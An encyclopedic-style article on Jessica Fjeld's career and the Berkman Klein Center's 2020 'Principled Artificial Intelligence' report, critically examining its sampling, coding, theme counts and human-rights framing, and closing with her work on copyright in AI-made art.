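# Jessica Fjeld and the "Principled Artificial Intelligence" report

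## Jessica Fjeld and how the report was made

Jessica Fjeld is a lawyer and the lead author of *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a comparison of thirty-six published statements on how people ought to develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. She wrote it at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society with Nele Achten, Hannah Hilligoss, Adam Nagy and Madhulika Srikumar. Between 2016 and 2019, companies, governments and advocacy groups published so many of these statements, or principles documents, that it was hard to tell whether they agreed. The five authors searched each document for forty-seven specific demands, such as "impact assessment", which they call principles. They sorted these into eight themes: fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and explainability, accountability, human control of technology, safety and security, promotion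 of human values, and the professional responsibility of the people who build AI. They concluded that a consensus was growing around the eight themes.

### From corporate law to the De|Center

Fjeld worked in corporate law and public broadcasting before she turned to AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, she studied law at Columbia, where she was managing editor of the *Journal of Law and the Arts*, and began her career in corporate transactions at the law firm Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom. She then joined the business and legal affairs department of WGBH, Boston's public broadcaster, where she advised television productions and the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. She is also a poet, with a master's degree in poetry and a book, *Redwork* (2018).

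In October 2016 Fjeld joined Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, where students do unpaid legal work for real clients, supervised by practising lawyers. The clinic's *Welcome Clinical Instructor Jessica Fjeld!* (2016) listed intellectual property, media and entertainment, and freedom of expression as her expected areas of work, but not AI. She rose to assistant director of the clinic, and for many years she also represented Berkman Klein on the board of the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies and outside groups work together to protect free expression and privacy online. Member companies sign a set of principles and let outsiders assess how well they keep them, so Fjeld had some familiarity with principles backed by outside assessment.

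She has since left the clinic. According to her Berkman Klein profile, she is now managing director of the De|Center and remains affiliated with Berkman Klein. The Cyberlaw Clinic's *Staff* page still lists her old titles of assistant director and lecturer on law, but the profile is more reliable. The staff page also lists her as a board member of the Global Network Initiative, which the profile describes as a past role, and she was writing for the De|Center by May 2025. The directory civictech.guide (2026), in its entry *The De|Center*, lists the organisation as active and describes its field as community-based research, corporate accountability and the design of technology. Fjeld's work there focuses on changes that would make everyday tools, such as messaging apps, safer for communities that face persecution by police and other state bodies.

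In *Calling All Technologists* (2025), an essay that the Berkman Klein Center excerpted, she urges technologists to build tools "futureproof against abuse by authoritarians and oligarchs". The tone is very different from that of the report's table of thirty-six documents, but she was already taking sides in 2020. Eight days after the report appeared, she warned in *Fast Company* that giving too much credence to the big technology companies was like "asking the fox for guidance on henhouse security procedures". Several of the documents she had compared came from those companies.

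### The need for a yardstick

Organisations had different reasons for writing AI principles. Google published its principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Several governments included ethical principles in the national AI strategies they were drafting. Advocacy groups wanted to set terms before the companies did. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, explain more generally that AI was already having a major effect on society, and that organisations responded with initiatives to establish what a socially beneficial use of it would be. Principles probably also appealed because they were easy to issue. There was almost no legislation specific to AI at the time, and a statement of principles doesn't have to be passed by a parliament.

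Floridi and Cowls called the result "principle proliferation" and worried that the volume would overwhelm and confuse people. Fjeld had run into the same problem. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, she recalls that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set of principles "every other day" and was keeping them in a clutter of browser tabs and printouts. She could see that some vocabulary recurred, but not how similar the documents were or which were outliers, so she felt the need for "some kind of yardstick".

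The team showed a first version in June 2019, when Hannah Hilligoss (2019) presented a draft chart of thirty-two documents in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*. The team wanted to know whether the documents were wildly divergent or had enough in common to suggest that norms were emerging. Some documents used the language of ethics while others drew on human rights law, and the team also wanted to know whether that choice affected the content. For each document they had collected up to eighty data points, including the organisation behind it, the date, the intended audience and the geographical scope, along with detailed information on the principles. Hilligoss invited comments and promised to release the dataset and a white paper that summer. The white paper came out on 15 January 2020, with thirty-six documents.

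The final report has the same eight themes that Hilligoss listed in June. Looking back in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), Fjeld singled out the convergence around general themes. How much that convergence shows depends on how the team chose and read the documents.

### Digital constitutionalism

Fjeld and her colleagues had a model in earlier work by Urs Gasser, then the executive director of Berkman Klein. *Towards Digital Constitutionalism?* (Gill, Redeker and Gasser, 2015) examined thirty attempts, dating from 1999 to 2015, to write something like a bill of rights for the internet. Some were statements by advocacy groups, some were official positions of intergovernmental organisations, and some were proposed laws. Gill and colleagues argued that their authors were nonetheless all taking part in one conversation about which rights people should have online and what should limit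 those who hold power there. They called this effort "digital constitutionalism".

"Constitutionalism" is a strong word for texts that were mostly not binding, but part of the case for it is historical. Redeker, in *Towards a European Constitution*, describes how campaigners began to publish comprehensive charters of internet rights around the time of the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations meeting held in two parts in 2003 and 2005, and how such charters then became a regular form of advocacy. Some of the demands later became law. The usual example is Brazil's Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 statute on the rights of internet users. A declaration without legal force may therefore still be worth reading as an early draft of later law, which is roughly what Gill and colleagues meant by "proto-constitutional".

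Digital constitutionalism has since drawn sharp criticism. *Reimagining Digital Constitutionalism* offers a modest defence of the idea, treating it as an unfinished, gradual discourse made up of exhortation. On that reading, applying the label to the documents does not imply that they constrain anyone.

Fjeld and her co-authors adopted the general approach. They too gathered texts of very different kinds, treated them as contributions to one conversation, and compared them theme by theme. But they departed from the model in an important way by including companies' guidelines for their own products. When Redeker, Gill and Gasser returned to the internet charters in 2018, they left out documents that only set rules for a single organisation, however important the organisation, because they were interested in attempts to change how the internet as a whole is governed. Google's principles are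 promises about its own conduct, while the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019 are recommendations to dozens of governments. If both contain a sentence about accountability, both get the same mark in the table. Giving them the same mark is reasonable in a study of vocabulary, but rather less so in a study of who has agreed to do what.

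Fjeld and colleagues write that they want to help "push the fractured, global conversation on the future of AI toward consensus". This is not improper, but readers should know that the people measuring the agreement also favoured it.

### Choosing and reading the documents

The team first defined a principles document as a published statement by an organisation of how AI in general ought to be developed, used and governed. This definition excludes texts that only describe the technology or forecast its effects, as well as texts about a single use of AI, such as weapons or self-driving cars. A code for self-driving cars may omit, say, a right to appeal against automated decisions simply because the question did not arise, and it would be misleading to record that gap as a disagreement. The team did not always apply this second exclusion strictly. The thirty-six documents include a Council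 of Europe charter on AI in judicial systems and a set of principles from the Monetary Authority of Singapore for the financial sector, each of which covers only one field.

From the documents that met the definition, the team picked by purposive sampling, which means that it chose cases deliberately, for their influence and variety, and made no attempt to draw them at random or to collect them all. For a field that produced a new document every few days, this was a sensible way to get a manageable set containing the texts people were actually arguing about. It has a price, though. A random sample supports an estimate, with a margin of error, for the whole population it came from. A purposive sample supports no such estimate, so a percentage in the report is a fact about these thirty-six documents and nothing wider. (Other researchers have since made larger collections.)

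Choosing documents for their influence creates another problem, because other authors copy influential documents. The G20 group of large economies took its AI principles of June 2019 from the OECD's principles of the month before, and both are in the set. Their agreement is real diplomatically, but the pair should count only once as evidence that separate groups thought about AI and reached the same conclusions.

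The team then coded the documents by hand, with one member reading each document and recording, by judgement, which principles it contained. They drew the list of principles from the documents themselves and fixed it after reading about twenty. From then on, they checked each text for the principles on the list. They grouped the principles into the eight themes. Accountability has ten principles, while human control of technology and promotion of human values have three each.

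A document counts towards a theme if it contains at least one of that theme's principles, and theme coverage is the share of the thirty-six documents that do. This standard is low, and it is easier to meet for some themes than for others, since accountability has ten principles and human control has only three. A document whose only accountability principle is a call for a monitoring body counts as much towards that theme as one with all ten.

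### How far the design can be trusted

Forty-seven yes-or-no decisions on thirty-six documents make 1,692 decisions, and many of them are debatable. Suppose that a company promises to "consider the effects" of a system before releasing it. One reader might record this as impact assessment and another might dismiss it as a pleasantry. The usual safeguard is for two people to code the same texts independently and compare their answers. Raw agreement flatters them, because two coders who answer "absent" most of the time will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore tend to report a corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa:

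κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If coders agree 90% of the time and would have agreed 80% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.5, which is mediocre. Fjeld and colleagues report no such measure. Only one person read each document, so they had no second set of answers to calculate one from.

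Coding errors probably affect the report's figures unevenly. Each document is about 2.8 percentage points of the total. If a coder misses one accountability principle in a document that has four others, the figure for that principle falls, but the document still counts toward the theme. Because the bar for including a document in a theme is low, theme figures, especially for the larger themes, should change little even with a fair amount of careless or idiosyncratic reading. Figures for single principles deserve more suspicion.

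The team's readings seem to have changed over time. In June 2019 Hilligoss reported that just under half of the thirty-two documents referred to human rights, which is fifteen at most. The final figure was 64% of thirty-six, or twenty-three. That is at least eight more, and the four added documents could account for only four of them. The team must have reread some documents, changed what it counted, or replaced part of the original set. Any of these might have been an improvement, but the counts depend partly on the team's decisions as well as on the texts.

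The choice of documents also had a geographical tilt, which affected the list of principles as well as the sample. The team built the list from the documents it read early on, and these leaned towards the United States and the European Union. Adding texts from elsewhere later makes the sample more varied but doesn't change the list, which is closed by then. The team covered five languages in all, and no document in the final set came from Africa.

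The Japanese government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) includes a principle of fair competition, which says that a country or company with a dominant share of AI resources should not use that position to collect data unfairly or compete unfairly. The team's list had no entry for competition, so the coders filed the principle under the nearest fit, "access to technology", which is part of promotion of human values.

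Although the two ideas are related, access to technology is about who gets to use AI and share in its benefits, while fair competition is about who holds power over the market. A single dominant company could give its AI away to everyone, which would satisfy the demand for access without addressing the Japanese concern about competition. The table counts that concern as support for "access to technology". It also omits competition as a subject, so readers cannot tell from the counts how many other governments or companies raised it.

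This also changes what it means that the eight themes stayed the same between June 2019 and January 2020, because with a closed list, a new document could only add to the existing themes, not create a ninth. Fjeld and colleagues could have fixed this by reopening the list whenever a new idea turned up and rereading every earlier document for it, though that is a lot of work for five people. They could at least have kept a separate record of whatever did not fit. They acknowledge the problem, describing their approach as partial and subjective, and they give the Japanese example themselves.

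## What the thirty-six documents say

All thirty-six documents include a principle of fairness or non-discrimination in some form, and nearly all cover privacy, accountability and transparency. The other four themes are less widespread. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values are each missing from eleven documents. The table gives the coverage that Fjeld and colleagues found for each theme, with one common and one less common principle from it.

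| Theme | Theme coverage | Documents | Number of principles | A common principle | A less common principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | 36 | 6 | Preventing bias and discrimination | Equality |
| Privacy | 97% | 35 | 8 | Privacy in general | Right to erasure |
| Accountability | 97% | 35 | 10 | Explicit "accountability" | Remedy for automated decisions |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | 34 | 8 | Explainability | Open government procurement |
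| Safety and security | 81% | 29 | 4 | Security | Predictability |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | 28 | 5 | Collaboration with affected groups | Scientific integrity |
| Human control of technology | 69% | 25 | 3 | Human control in general | Opting out of automated decisions |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | 25 | 3 | Benefit to society | Access to technology |

### Fairness, privacy and transparency

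Under the fairness principles, developers should prevent bias, use representative data, and involve a wide range of people in design. The documents differ over what fairness requires. In the narrower sense, it means treating like cases alike, so a lending system is fair if two applicants with the same income and credit history get the same answer. Equality, which the report lists as a separate principle, also requires that people have the same opportunities even where their circumstances differ. If past discrimination has kept one group's incomes low, a lender can treat like cases alike and still turn down far more of that group.

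The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of twelve rights and duties from a coalition of advocacy groups, leans towards the wider sense. The Public Voice argues in its explanatory memorandum that assessing objective outcomes is not enough, and that institutions must also consider existing inequalities that the system may amplify. It also acknowledges that there is no simple answer to what counts as unfair.

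Many of the privacy principles, such as consent and the right to have wrong information corrected, come straight from data protection law. The documents differ most sharply over how much control people should have over data about them. IBM promises users unconditional control in its guidelines, while the German government's AI strategy offers a right that holds only under certain conditions. A borrower who wanted a credit model to ignore her missed payments would have a good case under IBM's wording and probably a poor one under Germany's. "Principled Artificial Intelligence" still counts both documents equally towards the principle of control over the use of data.

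The documents split similarly on transparency, between a right to an explanation and a promise to explain what can be explained. The Public Voice says everyone has a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including "the factors, the logic, and techniques" behind it. It concedes in its memorandum that an individual may not be able to interpret a particular decision, but still expects the institution to make an explanation possible. Smart Dubai, the office that ran the emirate's digital programme, asked for less in its document. One of Dubai's principles is to make AI systems "as explainable as technically possible", according to *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

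A later text, the UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), shows how much that leaves open. ITU records that the country's AI office prepared this national guide with reference to the Dubai guidelines. It appeared too late for Fjeld's comparison. It says operators should consider giving people a way to request explanations, as far as current research "and the choice of model" allow. But the developer chooses the model, so a company that picks an opaque one also reduces what it must explain. In the guide's example, a woman whose credit card application fails learns that the algorithm used her credit history, age and postcode, but not why it rejected her. The guide then cites an American rule under which lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, such as a short time at the same address, and that kind of explanation, unlike the first, gives her something to dispute.

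### Responsibility and values

The ten accountability principles cover different stages of a system's life. Documents call for impact assessments before release, audits and monitoring bodies while the system is in use, and appeals, remedies and legal liability once something has gone wrong. Some documents support relying on the existing law of negligence, while others call for new liability rules. Negligence generally requires an injured person to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. That may be very hard when the system learned its behaviour from data and several companies helped build it. New rules could make the operator pay without proof of carelessness, though this might discourage some useful products. A company can accept accountability in principle and still stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on which approach a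 legislature chooses.

Professional responsibility is about the conduct of the people who build and deploy AI. Its principles include accuracy, responsible design, attention to long-term effects, collaboration with the groups a system affects, and scientific integrity. The theme is based on the idea that individual professionals have their own duties, but the Public Voice puts the primary responsibility on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy the systems. It says it chose the word "institution" to stress that the obligations are permanent. This makes sense because an engineer can leave the company while the system stays in use, but an institution acts through its staff, who may neglect a duty that isn't assigned to any of them.

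The theme of promoting human values has only three principles: AI should reflect human values and help people flourish, it should benefit society, and people should have access to it. Almost anyone could accept these, but it is unclear whose values they mean. The ITU study describes Dubai's version as AI systems that people have given "human values", but doesn't say which ones. The UAE guide says developers should build systems that learn and follow the norms of the community they serve. It also calls for respect for human rights, which conflicts with the first demand wherever a community's norms are discriminatory. The Public Voice starts from individual rights, so local custom has much less room to override them.

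### Safety and security

Fjeld and colleagues put safety and security in one theme but distinguish between them. Safety means that a system works properly and does not cause unintended harm. Security means that it can withstand outsiders who try to attack or misuse it. A self-driving car has a safety failure if it misses a stop sign in heavy rain, and a security failure if it misses the sign because someone has put a misleading sticker on the sign. More testing in bad weather would help with the first problem, while the second calls for people who try to think like an attacker. The theme's other two principles are security by design, which means building in protection from the start, and predictability.

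The Public Voice has separate obligations for public safety and cybersecurity. The public safety clause applies only to systems that direct or control physical devices. It doesn't cover, for example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, though the more general duty to assess risks would. The cybersecurity clause applies to every AI system, and the memorandum explains that even well-designed systems may become targets.

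The documents differ on what should happen when an assessment turns out badly. The Public Voice says that a project should not go ahead if the assessment reveals substantial risks. Smart Dubai published a self-assessment tool with its guidelines that gives a project an overall percentage score for ethics. A project that scores below 50% needs more mitigations "before the project is taken forward", which implies that it will continue once someone has improved it. The difference matters most for risks that no mitigation can reduce to an acceptable level, because the tool's instructions have no category for them.

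The boundary between this theme and the next is partly the work of Fjeld and her colleagues. Dubai, for example, asks for systems that are "safe, secure, and controllable by humans" under the single heading "Security", though the request covers two of the eight themes.

### Human control of technology

Twelve of the thirty-six documents (33%) call for human review of automated decisions, and three (8%) call for people to be able to opt out of them. The third principle in the human control theme covers more general statements that people should remain in charge. Twenty-five documents fall under the theme, and at most fifteen of them can include review or opting out. Fjeld and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their counts imply that at least ten documents count towards human control without giving the person affected either option.

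Even the documents that promise review may offer less than they seem to. The Public Voice states that everyone has "the right to a final determination made by a person". But its memorandum recognises that nobody can insert a human decision before each move of a self-driving car, so where an automated system fails, it interprets the right as requiring a person to assess the outcome afterwards. This may be good enough for a refused loan, because the bank can reverse the refusal, but after a collision it only settles who was to blame.

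In the UAE guide's example of how review might work, a bank decides on loans automatically and lets customers appeal to a human reviewer, but they must first fill in a form justifying the challenge. The guide approves of the form because it helps the reviewer and discourages challenges made without good reason. The form would presumably also discourage some people who have a good reason but don't know how to explain it.

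An opt-out is a stronger protection because it keeps the machine out of the decision altogether, and this may be why so few documents include one. Smart Dubai says only that operators should "consider" offering one. Its self-assessment tool treats "should" as a high level of recommendation and "should consider" as a moderate one, which carries less weight in the score. The tool raises an alert only when a project has neglected a highly recommended guideline, so an operator could offer no opt-out and receive no warning. The UAE guide kept the "should consider" wording in 2022.

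Fjeld and colleagues contrast Smart Dubai's wording with that of the European Union's expert group on AI, which asks for "meaningful opportunity for human choice". The context weakens this comparison, although the group's wording looks like the firmer commitment. The longer passage, which *Respect for human autonomy* reproduces from the group's 2019 guidelines, is about how to divide tasks between people and AI systems, especially at work. The group asks designers to leave some choices to humans, which is different from letting a bank's customer refuse an automated decision. If Fjeld's team counted this phrase as an opt-out, a stricter count would leave two documents, or 6%.

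The most demanding clause on human control is the Public Voice's duty of termination. An institution that has set up an AI system must shut it down "if human control of the system is no longer possible". The memorandum calls this the ultimate statement of accountability. The duty is much stronger than requiring that someone be able to override a decision or shut the system down. The UAE guide includes both of those requirements, but it asks for control only "to the extent permitted by technology". Under the Public Voice's rule, technical limits don't excuse an institution, because it must shut down any system that nobody can control.

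The clause has a practical gap, because an institution that has lost control of a system may also have lost the means of switching it off. To comply, it would need to build in, before release, a way of stopping the system that still works when every other form of control has failed. The guidelines do not state this requirement explicitly. They also leave open who decides that control has been lost, which matters because the institution with the duty to stop the system often earns money from it.

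### What it takes to count

The theme percentages don't show these differences because a document needs only one of a theme's principles to count. The clearest case is accountability, which appears in 35 of the 36 documents even though none of its ten principles appears in more than 25. The most common is explicit use of the idea of "accountability" itself, so ten documents count towards the theme without it. One document might ask only for impact assessments and another only for a monitoring body, and both would count despite sharing no accountability principle. The report does not give this example, but it follows from the counting rule.

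A rough calculation shows how much the rule favours the longer lists. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every document had a 30% chance of containing any given principle, independently of the others. The chance that it contains at least one principle from a theme of *n* is then

1 − 0.7ⁿ

This formula gives 97% for accountability, which has ten principles, 94% for privacy and transparency, which have eight each, and 66% for human control, which has three. The actual figures are 97% for accountability, 97% for privacy, 94% for transparency and 69% for human control. Fjeld and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it is only a rough guide, because organisations do not pick principles at random and a subject that many authors care about will naturally produce a longer list of demands. But the gap between accountability and human control could come largely from how the team divided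 up the themes, so it is weak evidence that organisations care less about human control. The formula underestimates coverage for fairness, which has six principles, giving 88% when the actual figure is 100%.

The report's wheel diagram gives a second measure, which is biased in the opposite direction. For each document and theme, a dot shows what share of the theme's principles the document contains. A document with two of the three human control principles scores 67% on that theme, while one with two of the ten accountability principles scores 20%. Readers who compare dots across themes may therefore conclude that documents cover human control more thoroughly than accountability, when much of the difference comes from the number of principles in each theme. The dots work better for comparing documents within a single theme.

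The identical OECD and G20 principles distort the counts much less. Counting the pair once would move explicit "accountability" from 25 of 36 documents to 24 of 35, or from 69.4% to 68.6%. Fjeld and colleagues do not make this correction either, but it could not shift any figure in the report by more than about three percentage points. Partial copying, where one organisation rewords another's list, could have a larger effect, and readers cannot detect it from the counts.

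### Whether the documents are converging

Fjeld and colleagues observe that the more recent documents tend to cover more of the eight themes, and they suggest that the themes may represent a "normative core" of principled AI. They make a stronger claim in the abstract than in the body of the report, describing a "growing consensus" and referring to the normative core without the "may".

The report refers readers to its diagram for the trend, but provides no table of themes covered by date and no statistical test. A simple test would compare each document's date with the number of themes it covers, from zero to eight, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong. With thirty-six documents from about three years, a modest trend would be hard to distinguish from noise.

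If all thirty-six documents covered all eight themes, there would be 288 pairings of document and theme. The published percentages imply 247, an average of nearly seven themes per document. Only four of the 41 gaps are in fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency. The other 37 are in safety and security, professional responsibility, human control and human values. Nearly all the documents, early and late, covered the first four themes, so any growing consensus has to come from later documents taking up the other four. It was already well under way by June 2019, when the Berkman Klein Center reported that many of the thirty-two documents in its draft covered all eight themes. Even in the final set, at most 25 documents can cover all eight, since only 25 cover human control.

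If the trend is real, it could have several causes. Organisations might have come to the same view of what AI requires, as the word "consensus" suggests. Later authors might have read the earlier documents and covered the same headings to avoid seeming careless. Or the later documents might be longer. The Public Voice's guidelines fit on a page, while a national AI strategy can run to a hundred, which leaves more room to include at least one principle from each theme. Comparing documents of similar length and type would help to separate these explanations, but the report doesn't do this.

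"Normative core" also implies more than a shared list of headings. Norms are rules about what people should do, and on several of these subjects the documents set different rules. For example, they agree that someone should be accountable but differ on when that person must pay. There is good evidence that by 2019 an organisation writing AI principles was expected to address most of the eight themes, but much weaker evidence that these organisations had accepted the same obligations.

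Fjeld and colleagues warn that broader coverage does not necessarily make a document better. A group may have good reason to concentrate on a few problems it understands. Under the counting rule, a document that covers every theme except human control could count as covering them all if its writers added one sentence asking operators to consider an opt-out.

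## Fjeld's legal arguments on human rights and AI-made art

Fjeld and her co-authors argue that international human rights law can help settle disputes over what words such as "fairness" require, because it has settled concepts and people whose job is to interpret them. Courts and expert committees have spent decades working out what counts as discrimination and when a state may intrude on someone's privacy. AI principles would supply detail about the technology, which the law lacks because the main human rights treaties date from long before anyone worried about training data or explainability.

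Suppose a bank's lending model gives lower scores to everyone from certain postcodes, where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. The bank can call this fair because it applies one rule to everybody, and a rejected applicant can call it unfair because the rule hurts their group most. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has a more definite test than "fairness". It considers a rule's effect as well as its purpose, and it accepts a difference in treatment only if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate. Lending to people who will repay is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is over whether postcode is a reasonable criterion. If the model predicts repayment just as well without it, the bank has a weak case.

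To find that out, someone has to audit the model, a kind of detail that AI principles contain. The auditor may need to know applicants' ethnicity, in which case fairness conflicts with privacy. Fjeld and colleagues expect human rights law to help with such conflicts too. The usual test is whether an intrusion has a basis in law, serves a legitimate purpose and goes no further than that purpose needs. A bank that collected the data for the audit alone would meet this test much more easily than one that added it to every customer's file.

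The law is less settled than this suggests. The committee's test doesn't define how large a gap between groups is acceptable, which is often what engineers want to know. The Covenant also binds states rather than banks, so the applicant's complaint would be that her government had failed to protect her. The United States ratified the Covenant on the basis that its main articles would not be directly enforceable in court, so she would have to rely on domestic law there.

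Courts can also be slow to interpret the law. In June 2020, Fjeld reported on the Cyberlaw Clinic's blog that an Indonesian court had just ruled against the government over its 2019 internet shutdowns in Papua and West Papua. The clinic had supported campaigners against the shutdowns. The ruling came too late for anyone who had needed a connection at the time, but a principle alone would not have given anyone the power to issue it.

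At least one of Fjeld's co-authors, Hannah Hilligoss, held this view before the comparison was finished. In 2018 she wrote with Vivek Krishnamurthy and Filippo Raso that human rights deserved "pride of place among the navigational aids" for AI. Their essay is excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *It's not enough for AI to be "ethical"* (2018).

### Which documents mention human rights

Twenty-three of the thirty-six documents mention human rights or a human rights instrument, but only five use human rights law as the framework for the whole document.

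Referring to human rights is very different from using them as a framework. Google's 2018 principles mention human rights in a promise not to build technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but most of the document would remain intact without that mention. The Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty International and other groups launched the same year, depends on human rights law for nearly all of its content. It starts from the existing right to equality and sets out what states must do about machine learning, what companies should do, and how people can obtain a remedy.

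Seven of the eight private-sector documents (88%) mention human rights, compared with six of the thirteen government documents (46%). The difference surprised Fjeld and colleagues, because human rights law traditionally governs how states treat people.

Several explanations are possible. Since 2011, the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights have set an expectation that companies respect human rights wherever they operate, and many large firms had a human rights policy before they wrote anything about AI. Governments were often writing strategies to promote an industry. A government may also have relied on its own constitution or data protection law, which would protect people even if its AI document didn't mention human rights.

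The difference may also be due to chance. If the thirteen references were distributed at random among the twenty-one documents, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about one time in twelve. Fjeld and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it treats the data as stronger evidence than they are, because it ignores that the team picked the documents deliberately. Small changes in coding also matter a good deal with groups this size. If the coders had counted one company fewer and one government more, the figures would be 75% and 54%, and the gap would fall from 41 percentage points to 21. The counts are a reason to doubt that companies avoided the language of human rights, but they can't support the claim that companies in general use it more than governments do.

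### Fjeld on companies and governments

Fjeld gave her views on who should turn principles into rules in the *Fast Company* article with the henhouse warning. Sundar Pichai of Google had just proposed his company's principles as a template for future laws, and Brad Smith of Microsoft had made a similar case for his company's at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

Her position was milder than the quip about foxes suggests. She agreed with both men that governments should regulate AI and build on existing principles, since law tends to grow out of social norms. She objected to starting from the companies' versions alone. On fairness, for example, some organisations wanted to ban biased data, some wanted more diverse development teams, and others wanted to use AI to uncover existing discrimination. A regulator who read only Google's and Microsoft's principles would see few of these options.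 She called AI principles a map for regulators, but added that "even a perfect map doesn't make the journey for you", as the Berkman Klein Center's *Google and Microsoft shouldn't decide how technology is regulated* (2020) quotes her.

Seven of the companies' eight documents mentioned human rights, but such mentions can have little legal substance. The best evidence for this is in *Emerging Consensus on 'Ethical AI'*, in which Fukuda‐Parr and Gibbons (2021) measured fifteen guidelines against three human rights principles (equality, participation and accountability) and the right to privacy. Although they had chosen the guidelines that were strongest on human rights and global health, only about half had a real basis in international human rights law. The others, which came disproportionately from corporations and other interest groups, tended to mention human rights without offering enforceable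 standards, and to focus on privacy at the expense of other rights.

Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons conclude that voluntary guidelines are changing the meaning of "human rights". If enough companies use the term to mean careful handling of data, regulators and the public may come to accept that meaning and neglect the parts of human rights law that are harder to honour, such as a remedy for people whom a system has harmed. A high count of references to human rights could therefore be a bad sign. The argument doesn't refute Fjeld and colleagues, who recorded frameworks separately from references. But it weakens the hope that the principles will take on the law's settled meanings, since the principles can also change how those meanings are understood. Fifteen guidelines are too few to establish how far this has gone, and a company that mentions human rights, even for show, still gives its critics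 a standard to hold it to.

Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons propose a remedy close to Fjeld's. They want governments and civil society to write stricter rules based on human rights law. But governments also violate human rights, and this later became Fjeld's main subject. Her Berkman Klein Center profile lists a course from autumn 2022 on rights-respecting technology amid authoritarianism and conflict. In a May 2025 essay subtitled "The Era of Neutrality Is Over", she called for technologists and lawyers who work with social movements to form a coalition and push for structural change, according to the center's summary. In 2020 she had wanted policymakers to restrain companies, but by 2025 she was asking for tools that would protect people whoever was in power. For example, a messaging app that stores no record of conversations protects its users from the police without a court victory. The change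 in her approach makes sense if she no longer trusted policymakers.

### How far rights have become duties

Some lawyers doubt that human rights law can do much to govern AI. Su (2022) considers three criticisms of it: that it is ineffective, that it cannot bring about structural change, and that powerful actors co-opt it. The third is much the same as Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons's criticism. Su still sees a place for human rights law in governing AI, but with "tempered expectations". Yuval Shany, an international lawyer who once chaired the Human Rights Committee, finds in a white paper for Oxford's work on AI ethics that hopes of holding technology companies to account for rights violations have mostly not been met. He recommends non-binding instruments for now.

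Two legal texts of 2024 go further than any document Fjeld and her colleagues could compare. One is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature that September. It requires the states that join to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies when it is not. It enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, which had not happened by the end of 2025.

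The convention is also weaker on companies than on public bodies, because a state must apply its rules to public authorities but may choose other measures for private companies. It does not cover national defence. The digital rights group Access Now quotes a complaint from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that the negotiators had ignored calls to avoid "vaguely worded commitments that turn rights into general principles". Fjeld and colleagues had hoped that rights would make principles more precise, but if the complaint is fair, the negotiators made rights vaguer instead.

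The other text, the European Union's AI Act, contains a duty closer to the "impact assessment" that the team looked for in each document. Before using certain high-risk AI systems, an organisation must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and how they might be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies a supervisory authority of the results.

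This duty is legally binding but narrow. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank with the postcode model would have to make an assessment. A private employer that used AI to sort job applications generally would not, although the Act also treats that use as high-risk. The duty itself does not require an organisation to abandon a system after a bad assessment, which the Public Voice demanded in 2018. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest.

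### An anatomy of AI-made art

Fjeld had encountered the problem of vague words earlier, in her work for artists. The Cyberlaw Clinic was advising people who made art with AI, and it found that reasonable collaborators came into conflict because they had never established what they were negotiating over. *A Legal Anatomy of AI-generated Art*, by Fjeld and her clinic colleague Mason Kortz, responds by dividing the process of making this art into parts that a lawyer can treat separately. They planned two comments, the first on the parts and the second on how copyright interests in them interact, with practical tips for drafting licences and handling disputes. They argue that once the parties share a vocabulary, "many areas of potential conflict evaporate".

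A painter might hire a programmer to train an image generator on scans of her paintings and on a photographer's pictures of the sea. She owns the copyright in her paintings and the photographer owns the copyright in his pictures, so she and the programmer may need his permission. Whether training on other people's work requires permission has been litigated extensively. When three artists sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, Fjeld told BuzzFeed News that the result was "a little hard to predict". Whoever wrote the code that does the learning owns the copyright in it, but copyright doesn't cover the method behind the code.

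The trained model is harder to classify. It consists of millions of numbers that a computer calculated, and it is doubtful that any person authored them. The programmer may be able to keep them as a trade secret, but the painter will probably feel that a model that produces images in her style is at least partly hers. The finished images, which both of them want to sell, may belong to nobody under American law.

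If their contract says only that the painter owns "the AI artwork", she may believe she has bought the model, while the programmer believes he sold her twelve pictures and can make more for his next client. A better contract would name the model separately and say who may run it after the exhibition. In February 2019 the clinic published template licence and collaboration agreements for such situations. However, a contract binds only the people who sign it. The painter can use it to stop the programmer from selling copies of the images, but she needs a copyright to stop a stranger who copies one from her website and prints it on mugs.

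### What the Copyright Office and the courts say

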